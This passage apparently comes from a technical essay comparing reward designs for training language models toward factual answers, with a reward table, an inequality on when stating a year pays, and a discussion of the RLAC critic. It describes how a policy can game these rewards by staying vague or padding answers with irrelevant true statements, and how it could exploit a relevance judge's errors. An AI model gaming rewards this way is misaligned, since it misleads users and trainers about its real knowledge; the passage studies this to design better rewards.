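| Vague about the year | 1 | 0.88 | 1, unless the validator rejects the vague remark |
| Original, with the year corrected | 1 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Eight true statements about stone arches | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |

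Only the knowledge-level reward puts the corrected answer above the vague one. If the policy has a probability p of getting the year right, stating it raises that reward on average when

$$0.94p + 0.63(1-p) > 0.88$$

or when p is above about 0.8. Under the binary reward, stating the year earns p and staying vague earns 1, so the reward alone never favours stating it. The knowledge-level reward is also the only one that clearly marks down the answer about stone arches, although it still pays for padding, since the padded answer earns more than the original.

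RLAC doesn't penalize irrelevance because its critic looks for factual errors. Wu and colleagues ask for biographies of four or eight sentences, which prevents very short answers but not irrelevant ones. A designer could let the critic name other faults, such as "this sentence doesn't help to answer the question". But the validator would then have to decide whether the complaint was fair, and it couldn't do that by checking Wikipedia. It would need a relevance judge, whose systematic errors the policy could again learn to exploit.
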